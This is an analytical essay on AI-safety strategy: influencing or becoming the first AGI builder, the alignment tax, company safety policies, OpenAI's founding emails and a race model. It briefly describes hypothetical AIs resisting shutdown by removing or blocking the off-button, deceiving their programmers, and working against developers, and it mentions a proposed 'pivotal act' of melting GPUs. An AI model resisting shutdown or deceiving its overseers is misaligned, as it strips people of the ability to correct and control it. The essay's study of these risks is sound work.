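Yudkowsky thought that giving up a technology altogether was impossible because it usually requires everyone to cooperate. He argued that slowing a dangerous technology requires a majority to cooperate, while a local effort can speed up a safer one. He didn't rule out plans that need a majority, but he warned that they take decades and that history books mostly record the few movements that succeeded. He wrote that raising a hundred million dollars is hard but vastly easier than changing global politics. He and his colleagues also expected AI to bring competitive advantages so large that a restrictive global treaty would be hard to enforce.

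Yudkowsky thought the choice of plan has to depend on what AI turns out to be like. If no single AI can cause a global catastrophe, a majority plan is enough, because researchers would copy the designs that worked and governments could penalise anyone whose AI did damage. But if there is what he called a first-mover effect, the first AI past some threshold can determine everything that happens afterwards, so only that AI matters. A single group would then be enough, but it would have to get friendliness right on its first try, before anyone builds an AI to a lower standard.

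He thought the situation would be hopeless if a single AI could destroy humanity but no AI could stop people from building more, because one of them would eventually do so. He considered a first-mover effect more likely and planned for it, but intended to switch to a majority plan if AI improved without sudden jumps.

The first-builder view depends on the same question, because a safe first AI protects people only if it or whoever controls it can prevent or withstand dangerous AIs that others build later. Otherwise, the second builder matters as much as the first. Several companies now release models of similar ability within months of each other, so "whoever builds it first" may have to mean the leading half-dozen developers, who would be harder to influence than a single company but much easier than the whole world.

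### Five conditions

To influence the first builder, safety advocates have to do five things:

1. Identify the likely builders.
2. Reach them while they can still change what they are building.
3. Offer them a method that works.
4. Make the method cheap enough for them to adopt.
5. Ensure that they keep using it when a rival is close behind.

If each of the five steps had an 80% chance of success and the steps were independent, the plan would succeed about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). At 60% each, it would succeed about 8% of the time. The steps aren't independent, since a method that takes few resources is also easier to keep using under pressure. But a company can employ hundreds of safety researchers and still build something dangerous because one of the other steps failed.

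Identifying the likely builders was harder than it looks in hindsight. In the early 2010s, *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* gave Goertzel's OpenCog as its example of an AGI that people would develop regardless of what the Singularity Institute did. In a 2013 meeting transcribed in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Yudkowsky said that neural networks had "lost", and Jacob Steinhardt, then a doctoral student in machine learning, told him they were "the hottest thing around". All the leading AI companies have since built their systems on neural networks.

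Someone closer to the field could have made a better guess. At the same 2013 meeting, Dario Amodei, then a scientist at Stanford, suggested that Google would probably build a broad, human-level vision system. But OpenAI did not exist until 2015, and Amodei co-founded Anthropic only in 2021, so nobody could have sent either company a safety manual in 2013. Advocates could have written one for whoever came along, or persuaded people who would later start such companies, including Amodei himself.

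### Whether anyone can hand over safety

Yudkowsky said in 2013 that he had never had much hope of making "a random AGI project 30 years from now" safe by bringing it research results. Its developers, whether or not he was one of them, would need to have worked from the beginning with far more concern for safety than those of any existing project. Muehlhauser compared the problem to autopilot software. Engineers who need guarantees about how a system behaves choose a different architecture from engineers who just want something that works, and he expected the fastest route to AGI to be a "massive kluge" of machine learning.

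Amodei asked whether this applied to every part of an AI, or whether somebody could, for example, put a good vision system released by Google inside a Friendly AI. Yudkowsky was mostly happy with that, provided that the part only formed beliefs and used a well-understood learning method. He was more nervous about parts that chose actions, especially if they could change the AI's own code, because one mistake there might permanently alter the AI's purpose. He still doubted that anyone could add safety to a finished AI.

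He treated beliefs and goals differently because "reality bites back" against false beliefs. An AI that thinks objects fall upwards makes bad predictions, which the working parts of the system can detect and correct. If a tenth of its goals are wrong, nothing in the world contradicts them, and the other nine tenths give the AI no obvious reason to correct them. A builder may therefore fix faulty beliefs to make the product work without finding the faulty goals.

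Steinhardt thought safety could be added after a project had started, and that the more safety research people had done, the later they could add the results. Building safety in from the beginning requires the least research but the most persuasion, because someone has to convince the builders before they start. Anyone who reaches a company late can still help, but needs a much better method.

Neither side had such a method ready. Yudkowsky offered the shutdown button as an example of what was missing. Steinhardt suggested an easily written program that always stops soon after it reads a particular signal. Yudkowsky replied that this was a property of the machine and not of the mind running on it. An AI that wants to stack red blocks as high as possible will stack fewer if someone turns it off, so it has a reason to build itself a new machine without the button, or to put its hand in the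 way. He wanted an AI that keeps the button while rewriting itself and doesn't block a person who reaches for it. Steinhardt agreed that the problem mattered but thought researchers would have to solve several others first.

### A 40% chance of being 40% safe

*Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, written with Kaj Sotala, makes the clearest early case for helping other builders. It describes the Singularity Institute's plan as developing a perfect theory and then using it to build a safe AGI before anyone else finishes. The institute led in theory because almost nobody else was working on it, but it had no such lead in building anything. Some of its people still expected to finish first because they thought their design principles would be much better than everyone else's. The paper questions this, because even a design that starts from a good theory needs years of practical work and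 many compromises.

The essay illustrates the alternative with invented numbers. A project with a 10% chance of achieving complete safety is less attractive than one with a 40% chance of achieving a method that is 40% likely to keep people safe, because the second gives a 16% chance of safety overall (0.4 × 0.4). The institute could keep working on its theory while it or the builders developed imperfect protections for the messy systems that were coming. The institute would need these protections anyway, because its own proof might contain a mistake.

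Yudkowsky replied that when people think their idea has a 40% chance of working, they usually haven't examined it closely enough to see that it has no chance. His main example was an AI that rewrites itself a billion times. If each rewrite carries an independent one-in-a-billion chance of corrupting its goals, the AI has about a 63% chance of going wrong at some point. If the chance per rewrite is one in a million, failure is practically certain. A safety method therefore has to prevent the risk from recurring with every change, and a builder who settles for rough estimates may never notice this.

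The arithmetic is correct, but it applies to an AI that rewrites itself without anyone checking the results. Companies have so far trained a new model every few months and tested it before release, which gives them some chance to catch mistakes before they accumulate. His argument becomes more relevant as AI takes over building its successors. It also doesn't show that his own approach, on which MIRI later admitted making little progress, had a better chance than 16%.

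Readers then argued about whether several weak safeguards add up to a strong one. If three safeguards each stop 70% of dangerous actions and fail independently, 2.7% get past all three (0.3³). If the same trick defeats all of them, 30% get through and the extra safeguards add nothing. One reader thought several safeguards must be safer than one, while another expected a superhuman AI to find a single flaw that nobody had imagined. Both agreed that the safeguards could fail but disagreed about how much their failures would overlap.

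Yudkowsky accepted the use of alarms that detect, for instance, an AI starting to look for ways to deceive its programmers. But he thought the right response to an alarm was to abandon the whole approach. He expected careless builders to fix the particular fault, declare the AI safe and carry on. A company with customers waiting and a rival close behind has a strong incentive to do that.

### Redirecting researchers

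Advocates could also influence builders earlier, through the research those builders rely on. *Publish AI Research Guidelines* suggests that it may be much easier to persuade AI researchers to change direction than to quit. The institute could publish recommendations on which lines of AI research would help make AI friendly and which would mainly help someone build a dangerous AI.

Research guidelines have an advantage over asking researchers to wait, because those who follow them keep their jobs and can still publish papers. But whoever writes the guidelines would have to understand every major area of AI well enough to judge it and have a good idea of what a friendly design looks like. A list of especially dangerous research could also attract the wrong readers, so *Publish AI Research Guidelines* raises the possibility of leaving those subjects out.

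In Open Philanthropy's transcript, Yudkowsky and Amodei disagreed about what would get researchers to help. Yudkowsky thought he had to turn a vague worry into a precise mathematical problem before anyone would work on it, a step he considered about half the work. Amodei thought it would be enough to explain in plain English what the problem was and why it mattered. Steinhardt expected precise problems to attract more people because researchers could get a paper out of them with little effort.

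Amodei tried his approach in 2016, when he, Steinhardt, Paul Christiano and three colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The paper explained five problems in ordinary machine-learning terms. One was how to stop a cleaning robot from knocking over a vase when doing so would get it across the room faster. The paper became one of the most widely cited in the field, which supports Amodei's view about attracting researchers. But neural networks were also improving quickly by then, which made the problems easier to take seriously.

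Holden Karnofsky, who had called the 2013 meeting, wanted MIRI to go further and help turn friendliness into an academic field as large as string theory, because the problem was too hard for one small team. Yudkowsky said he would be more enthusiastic if he could imagine a world where everyone knew how to build a Friendly AI but, five years earlier, nobody had known how to build an AGI. He estimated that about a tenth of the work on Friendly AI concerned its goals and the rest was building an AI to an unusually strict standard. If so, publishing everything would give careless builders most of what they needed.

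Safety research that appeals to builders can also make building AI more profitable, as probably happened with reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce answers that people rate highly. Delaney and colleagues note that researchers first developed it as a safety technique, but that it also makes a system more likely to respond helpfully. Every builder wanted it, and it helped turn language models into popular products.

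### The alignment tax

A company may reject a safety method that works if using it means giving up too much. In a 2019 talk, Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, popularised the term "alignment tax" for whatever a developer gives up to make a system safe, including time, money, computing power and performance. People can find methods that reduce the tax, or they can make developers more willing or able to bear it. If there were no tax, almost everyone would make their systems safe, since hardly anyone wants an AI that ignores their wishes.

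Suppose a careful company needs 24 months to build an advanced AI and its nearest rival needs 30. Safety work lengthens the company's project by a given percentage, and the rival may or may not take that extra time too.

| Alignment tax | Careful company finishes | Rival finishes without paying | Rival finishes if it also pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Month 26.4 | Month 30 | Month 33 |
| 25% | Month 30 | Month 30 | Month 37.5 |
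| 50% | Month 36 | Month 30 | Month 45 |

Suppose a careful company needs 24 months to build advanced AI and would finish six months before an unsafe rival. If safety work adds 10% to its development time, it still finishes more than three months ahead, but if the work adds 50%, the rival finishes six months before it. If safety work slows both companies by 50%, the careful company still finishes first. If only the careful company does the work, it can add just under 25% to its development time without losing its lead, or about 4% if the lead is one month. A safety method that the company can use one year without losing its lead may therefore take too long the next year if the rival has narrowed the gap.

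The tax can also accumulate. Suppose safety costs a company a tenth of its income from each generation of models, and it spends the rest on the next generation. After five generations, its budget would be 59% of what it would have been without the tax (0.9⁵). A small tax may matter more to a company that must win customers every year than to one that must finish a single project.

Some of the best early evidence showed that making a model safer could also make it a better product overall. In 2022 OpenAI used human feedback to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. For the largest version, this took less than 2% of the computing power used to train the original model, GPT-3. Human raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The training made the models slightly worse at some standard tests, but OpenAI recovered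 most of the loss by mixing in some of the original training data.

This may not last, because people can rate a chatbot's answer to a simple question but struggle to judge work they don't understand. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight. Christiano proposed getting around it in stages. A person working with many copies of a trusted AI can do more than a person alone, so developers could train a stronger AI to imitate the whole team, then give copies of the new AI to a person and repeat. If this worked, it would keep the tax low, since the developer would get a system that was both safer and more capable. But an undetected mistake in one round could carry over into the next.

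Other kinds of safety could take far longer. The participants in the 2013 meeting discussed an "oracle", an AI that answers questions without having goals of its own. Yudkowsky thought an oracle might be possible but would take 50 years longer to build than a Friendly AI, because people would have to design it without help from any goal-directed AI. Amodei pointed out that this made an oracle slow to build rather than impossible. But no company would wait 50 years while others went ahead, so an oracle would be useful only if the whole world agreed to wait.

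Yudkowsky thought the problem could turn out easier than he expected if AI systems proved easy to look inside. Companies would then do so without outside pressure, because a program is easier to fix when you understand it. He was pessimistic about this, since researchers usually looked for whatever worked and tried to explain it afterwards. He said that when a method is too hard to explain, they give up trying "and use it anyway, of course".

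### What the companies study

If companies mostly adopt safety measures that cost little or improve their products, their research is likely to favour such measures too. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) examined papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They found 80 on how to develop AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale harm, and assigned each to the research area it fitted best.

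Of the 80 papers, 31 were about improving human feedback and 19 were about mechanistic interpretability, the study of what a model's internal numbers mean. Together, these made up 63% of the total. Only two papers were about safety by design, which includes formal proofs about how a system will behave and is the area closest to MIRI's hopes. One involved a model organism, a system that researchers deliberately give a fault in order to study it. None was mainly about the dangers of many AIs interacting, or about how to use an AI safely when it might be working against its developers.

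Delaney and colleagues identified three reasons for a company to pay for safety research: it can improve the company's reputation, help it comply with regulations or make its products more useful. Training a chatbot on human feedback prevents embarrassing answers and makes it more helpful. Having two AIs argue in front of a human judge might one day help people supervise very capable systems, but it does little for today's products. Delaney and colleagues did not expect companies to gain much more incentive to study model organisms, interacting AIs or safety by design, and thought those areas might progress slowly unless someone else paid for them.

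Counting papers is a crude way to measure effort, because one paper can matter more than ten others and companies keep some safety work secret to protect it from attackers or competitors. Delaney and colleagues may have been too pessimistic about model organisms, because Anthropic has published more of these experiments since 2024, including one in which teams searched a model for a goal that their colleagues had hidden in it. Safety researchers inside a company can evidently do some work that has no obvious commercial use.

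All three companies had founders who cared about large-scale AI risks, but Delaney and colleagues left the companies' values out of their analysis. They thought it was unclear how those values would affect the choice of research, and they expected profit to matter more as the sums of money grew. Values are harder to leave out of the first-builder view, because influencing a builder partly means getting it to do unprofitable safety work.

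### Safety staff and board seats

Safety advocates have also tried to influence the companies from inside, by working for them or funding them in return for a say. In 2013 Karnofsky, Amodei and Christiano discussed how to influence a future AGI project. In 2017 the grant-making organisation that Karnofsky led gave OpenAI $30 million over three years, and he joined its board. Amodei and Christiano were already working there.

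OpenAI's Superalignment team was the most ambitious test of the approach. The company announced the team in July 2023, aiming to solve the main technical problems of controlling superintelligence within four years. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team, and OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by that date. That amount was fixed, so if OpenAI's supply grew tenfold, the team's share would fall to 2%.

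Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his group had struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* later reported that the team never received anything close to the promised 20%. OpenAI kept other safety staff and moved some of the team's members to different groups, so its safety research continued. But a company can promise a safety team generous resources and then not provide them, and the staff can do little except complain or resign.

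When safety staff leave, the company loses people who can object from inside, but other companies can still use what those people discovered. The team had published a study of whether a weak model can supervise a much stronger one, much as people may one day have to supervise superhuman AI. Leike continued similar research at Anthropic, and in 2026 Anthropic's automated researchers worked on the same problem.

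Staff and investors can limit a board's power, so a board seat may offer less of an advantage over a research job than it appears to. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days with a mostly new board. The directors did not present the dismissal as a decision about the safety of a particular model, so it isn't a direct test of whether a board can stop a dangerous one. Still, a board that cannot keep a chief executive dismissed against the wishes of staff and investors would probably struggle to halt the company's most valuable product.

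### Written promises

A company can try to protect its safety measures from later pressure by committing to them in advance. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which listed dangerous capabilities that a model might develop and the protections each would require. The policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not provide those protections in time. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. That month, sixteen companies at a summit in Seoul agreed to write such frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set.

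This was probably the most impressive success so far for the first-builder view. One company had adopted a safety practice, and within a year its main rivals had agreed to something similar without any law requiring it. But each company wrote its own limits, judged whether it had reached them, and could change its policy. In 2024 Anthropic also reserved the right to lower its requirements if another developer was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections, and OpenAI added a comparable provision in 2025.

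Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and dropped its general pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. In *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, Semafor (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published safety plans and regular reports about the risks of Anthropic's models.

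Anthropic mainly argued that a careful company that stops alone can make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections then set the pace and the careful company can no longer do useful research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were going ahead. The company also said that tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that some of the strongest security measures would probably require government help.

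Critics read the change as evidence that companies abandon voluntary promises when they become hard to keep. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, titled its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told *Time* that Anthropic seemed to be moving into triage because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with capabilities. He also worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually, without any single moment setting off an alarm.

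Anthropic's argument is reasonable if its rivals really would continue and its own models are safer. But Anthropic judged both questions itself, with billions of dollars depending on the answers. Any developer that considers itself more responsible than its rivals can make the same argument. The critics are right that the old pledge mattered most in the situation where Anthropic has now withdrawn it, since a company with a comfortable lead can pause without giving up much.

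Anthropic can still pause under the new condition, and it suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks in the summer of 2026. But the condition makes a promised pause least likely when the race is closest. If two companies with the same policy were tied, neither would be committed to pausing, because neither would have a lead, even if both believed that their next model was unsafe.

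## Becoming the first builder, and the race that follows

People who care about safety can avoid most of the problems of influencing other builders by building advanced AI themselves. They no longer have to guess which company will finish first, persuade its managers or check whether it keeps its promises. If their project wins, they decide how much safety work it does. This is the most ambitious version of the first-builder view, and the founders of several leading AI companies have acted on something like it.

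But a new project is also a new competitor. If the others cut corners to stay ahead of it, a disaster could become more likely even if the newcomer is more careful than any of them.

### Why the founders started their companies

The idea of becoming the first builder started with the Singularity Institute, which never came close to building a Friendly AI. Yudkowsky gave the institute's reasoning as "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us" in a video online by 2011, explaining that nobody would get a Friendly AI unless somebody built one.

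Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Legg had told Yudkowsky in 2008 that a careful group that doesn't finish first is unlikely to affect the future, and in a 2011 interview he called AI his number one risk for the century. Somebody who believes both has a good reason to try to build AGI first and carefully, though Legg didn't give this as his motive in either remark. People also start AI companies because they find AI exciting or expect to make money, and his remarks don't show which reason mattered most.

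The reasons for founding OpenAI are much better documented, because Elon Musk later sued the company and the case made the founders' emails public. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email, which appears in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, also proposes a "Manhattan Project for AI". Altman hoped to hire many of the top 50 or so researchers, give the technology to the world through a nonprofit and still pay people as a start-up would.

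A month later he suggested that the lab's mission be "to create the first general AI" and use it for individual empowerment, with safety as "a first-class requirement". Five people would govern the lab and decide how to use the technology when it wasn't obvious what was good for the world. Musk agreed to all of it, according to The Decoder. That November, Altman wrote in an email, which OpenAI later published, that he planned for the bylaws to require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity.

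This is almost a pure statement of the first-builder view. In his two early emails, Altman did not discuss how Google might respond to a new rival.

Around the start of 2016, weeks after OpenAI's public launch, Hassabis wrote to Musk that there were many good arguments that OpenAI's approach was "actually very dangerous" and might increase the risk to the world. He pointed to a blog post by Scott Alexander about OpenAI's plan to share its work openly. In an email published by Internal Tech Emails, Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI founder, explained the post's concern that if a hard takeoff happens and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous build the unsafe kind. He answered that OpenAI should share less as it got closer to building AGI. Hassabis had an obvious interest in discouraging a competitor, but that doesn't make his argument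 wrong.

Musk's fear was partly about Hassabis himself. In a 2016 email quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016*, he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its winning would be really bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". The founders had set up OpenAI because they didn't trust someone else with AGI, but within two years they didn't trust each other with it either. In 2017, they argued about who should control the lab. Greg Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that its goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship" and that they shared his concern about Hassabis. For that reason, they said, it was a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator. According to *OpenAI email archives from Musk v. Altman*, they also told Altman that they hadn't been able to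 trust him fully.

The lawsuit did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose. A jury found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026). The emails may be unrepresentative, since they became public through the lawsuit and OpenAI released some of them in its own defence. They are still better evidence than a mission statement, because the founders were writing to each other and not to the public. But Altman was trying to win over a rich donor who feared Google, so he had a reason to bring Google up.

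Seven former OpenAI leaders started Anthropic in 2021, according to KTVU's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*. The company has since called its position a calculated bet that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers who focus on safety should be at the frontier. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also talks about a "race to the top", in which a company adopts good practices and its rivals feel pressure to copy them. For this to work, Anthropic has to be near the front, but it doesn't have to win. These explanations came later and may be tidier than the founders' reasons at the time.

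The evidence is uneven for a single chain in which the institute inspired DeepMind, DeepMind provoked the founding of OpenAI, and disappointment with OpenAI produced Anthropic. The emails document the second link well. As for the third, people certainly moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, but that doesn't show why they left.

The first link is harder to establish. Wei Dai's *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025) cites an article according to which Legg first came across the idea of AGI in a 2000 talk by Yudkowsky, and DeepMind's founders later met the investor Peter Thiel through Yudkowsky. Altman tweeted in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funded and was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was in a good position to know about OpenAI, but he was writing more than seven years later about a prominent critic of his company. Yudkowsky probably had some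 influence on both companies, but none of this shows that anyone started a company because the institute planned to build an AI and they wanted to build one first.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to study how competition affects safety. Carl Shulman was a research fellow at MIRI when he contributed to the paper, so MIRI had this analysis in the same year that it kept open the option of building an AI itself.

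The model has four quantities:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and μ (the Greek letter mu), with every value equally likely.
- *s* is the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is the enmity between teams, from 0 to 1.

Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI is safe with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own safe AI at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe AI at 1 − *e*, so a team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0 and considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1. When μ is large, skill matters more than skipping precautions, which can add at most one point to a team's score.

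Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation in 2013, when organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Under this assumption, all the teams face the same choice, so we can look for a Nash equilibrium, which here is a safety level that no team would gain by leaving if all the others kept to it.

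If everyone chooses *s*, each team wins with probability 1/*n*. Now let one team cut its safety by a tiny amount, ε:

1. The chance that its best rival was ahead by less than ε is about ε/μ, however many rivals there are, so its chance of winning rises by ε/μ.
2. Each time this turns a loss into a win, the team gains *se*, because its own AI is worth *s* to it and the rival's was worth only *s*(1 − *e*).
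3. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases its AI is now slightly more dangerous, which loses it ε/*n*.

At equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so (ε/μ) × *se* = ε/*n*, which gives *s* = μ/(*ne*). Safety can't exceed 1, so the full formula is *s* = min(1, μ/(*ne*)), as in the paper.

With two teams, μ = 1 and *e* = 1, both teams choose *s* = 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time. The table shows what happens if one team chooses a different *s* while the other stays at 0.5.

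| One team's safety | Chance that it wins | Value to that team | Chance of a safe outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 59.5% | 0.238 | 44% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.250 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 40.5% | 0.243 | 54% |
| 0.83 | 22% | 0.185 | 57% |
| 1 | 12.5% | 0.125 | 56% |

The third column confirms that 0.5 is the best choice for a team that thinks only of itself. In the last row, a team insists on complete safety and so starts half a point behind. It wins only if its capability exceeds its rival's by more than 0.5, which happens 12.5% of the time (0.5² ÷ 2). Its AI is then certain to be safe, but the other 87.5% of the time the world gets the rival's AI, which has a 50% chance of being safe. The chance of a safe outcome is therefore 0.125 × 1 + 0.875 × 0.5, or about 56%, up from 50%. Even a team that cares only about the world should stop at about 0.83, because beyond that the added safety doesn't make up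 for losing more often.

The results are worse for someone who starts a third company to make the race safer. If the newcomer behaves like the other two, all three settle at a safety level of one third, and the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. If the newcomer insists on complete safety, the other two adjust to a safety level of about 0.48. The newcomer then wins less than 4% of the time, and the chance of a safe outcome is 50.1%, almost the same as before the newcomer joined.

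The founders could do more good by reducing hostility. With two teams, halving *e* to 0.5 makes both completely safe in this example, as does doubling μ. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI similarly promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to AGI, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and help it instead.

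### Why knowing more can make the race worse

Information makes the race more dangerous in this model, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. If each team in the example knows its own capability but not its rival's, it sets its safety at half its capability, since a stronger team can be more careful and still win. The winner's capability averages two thirds, so its safety averages one third and the risk of disaster is 67%.

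If both teams know both capabilities, the outcome depends on the leader's lead, Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, which gives it an AI worth about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). To make overtaking pointless, the leader has to keep *s* at or below Δ/*e*. With *e* = 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead can choose a safety level of at most 0.2. The average lead between two random teams is one third, so the risk of disaster is again 67%.

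In the model, the race is always safest when nobody knows anything. Which of the other two cases is worse depends on the parameter values, and public knowledge can be the safer of the two when both μ and *e* are low. Today's AI companies are probably closest to the public case, because they publish test results and can try each other's products.

This doesn't mean companies should hide their progress. In the model, teams use information only to judge how much safety to give up. Real companies can also use it to check whether a rival is keeping an agreement, and Armstrong and colleagues admit that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach.

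The model also assumes that every bit of safety slows a team down, so the alignment tax can never be zero or negative. One reader of the paper raised this in a LessWrong thread called *AI arms race*, arguing that developers have to make a system safe in some respects for it to work at all in the real world. Another reader suggested adding a government regulator to the model. The model has a single winner at a single moment, so nobody can learn from a small accident or catch up later. It also assumes that each team knows exactly how dangerous its own AI is, whereas a real team might believe its safety level is 0.9 when it is 0.5.

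The model assigns capability at random, and leaving out differences in skill is the omission that matters most to safety-minded founders. A founder may reply that her team is better at building AI as well as more careful. If the careful team in the two-team example had an extra half point of capability, it could choose complete safety and still win half the time, and the chance of a safe outcome would be 75% if its rival stayed at 0.5. This is the best argument for a careful group to build AI, because it could gain a lead and give it up for safety. But it can't do this if it needs the whole lead to stay in business.

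### Wei Dai's case against the institute's plan

MIRI gave up on building a Friendly AI mainly because alignment turned out to be so hard. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had been arguing against the plan since 2004, thinks it was a bad plan even given what people knew then. He intends his objections to hold even if alignment had been easy, so he would reject the defense that nobody knew how hard it was and the plan was worth trying in case it was easy.

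He first argues that the institute was relying on untested philosophy. An AI with the power to shape the future needs some account of what makes anything good, and philosophers have argued about that for thousands of years without agreeing. He thinks Yudkowsky was too confident in his own account, and that nobody should try to settle the question on a deadline and then build the answer into an AI.

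A small team could also miss safety problems that are real but hard to notice or explain, which he calls "illegible". The team could never be confident enough that it had found them all, so switching the AI on would be reckless, and never switching it on would make the plan pointless. When another participant imagined a team that had checked everything three or four times, he compared the situation to cryptography. Some codes had published security proofs that the whole field could check, but turned out years later to be insecure because a proof relied on a false assumption. A small team working quickly and in secret would have a much harder problem and far fewer people checking.

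A team that is 70% sure its AI is safe shouldn't switch it on if the alternative is to keep working. But if somebody else is about to switch on an AI that is only 20% likely to be safe, going ahead could be the less reckless choice. The comparison is persuasive, but the dilemma is too simple.

Two more objections concern power and consent. If the plan had worked, a handful of people would at some point have had the power to alter or destroy the world. Most of the public would not have trusted them with it, so the team would have had to break ethical rules that most people accept. He compares this with the 2025 superintelligence statement, whose signers want broad scientific agreement and public support before anyone builds such a system.

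Finally, he argues that the plan predictably inspired DeepMind and OpenAI to join the race and made it harder for people who wanted a pause to get attention or money. He would have preferred the institute to publicise the dangers and look for ways to make people more intelligent. He later suggested using cloning or embryo selection to raise more geniuses and trying to delay AI until they were old enough to work on the problem.

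### The replies

Steven Byrnes replied to Wei Dai's post with a comment he described as roughly 75% honest opinion and 25% devil's advocacy. He thought the post had confused the decision to try to build a Friendly AI with the decision to tell as many people as possible that superintelligence was coming and might be dangerous. Talks and introductions to investors belong to the second, and Yudkowsky could have made either decision without the other. Byrnes guessed that Hassabis had expected the institute to fail to build anything powerful and so had no reason to race it, especially as DeepMind chose a very different technical approach.

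The emails about OpenAI fit this view, since Altman and Musk worried about Google and didn't mention the institute as a competitor. Byrnes accepted that the publicity had probably brought AGI closer and had also helped create the field of alignment. This is awkward for Wei Dai, who in 2004 had recommended more publicity about the dangers.

Byrnes also argued that listing a plan's faults doesn't show it was a mistake. As he understood it, the case for building a Friendly AI was always that this was a very bad plan and every other plan was worse. He expected a government-run international AI laboratory to have most of the same faults. It would use disputed philosophy, miss hidden problems and give a few people enormous power. He didn't think more geniuses would help either, because today's geniuses mostly don't work on alignment, and in his view they have done more to advance dangerous AI than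 safe AI.

He is right that the plan should be compared with alternatives. But his conclusion depends on the belief that somebody will eventually build superintelligence whatever anyone does. If people can prevent or greatly delay it, each fault on the list is a reason to do so instead of following the plan.

Wei Dai's post originally described MIRI's plan as building a Friendly AI "to take over the world". Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disputed this. He had spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about ten years, and in his experience they wanted to make technical progress, build a public research field and help the people who would make the big decisions think more clearly. He allowed that MIRI might have tried to build something itself during the four or five years when it kept most of its research secret. Wei Dai changed the wording to "world-altering".

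Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, raised the idea of a "pivotal act", a single action large enough to end the danger from other people's AIs. She recalled discussions at MIRI of using an AI to melt all the world's GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI. Somebody had suggested using AI to make billions of dollars instead, and was told that this was far too small. Habryka replied that there is an enormous difference between trying to take over the world and advising whoever is about to build a very powerful AI on how to use it. Wei Dai doubted that melting the chips would work, since everyone would start making new ones the next day.

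Wei Dai and Habryka were mostly talking about different periods. Wei Dai meant the years up to about 2013, when Yudkowsky was saying openly that the institute's job was to build a Friendly AI. Habryka's experience began later, and after rereading the old arguments he agreed that some people had wanted to build AI. The early documents support Wei Dai, at least about Yudkowsky's intentions, but they can't show what the institute would have done if it had found a design that seemed to work.

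Habryka thought MIRI's later behaviour was some evidence on that. Carl Shulman had predicted years before that a small, careful team could abandon any line of research it couldn't show to be safe, and MIRI did abandon its secret project. This counts in MIRI's favour, but the project was easy to abandon because it wasn't working. Wei Dai thought the world was lucky that MIRI's ideas had failed so clearly, because MIRI would have been tempted to continue with a design that almost worked.

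### Whether it pays to race

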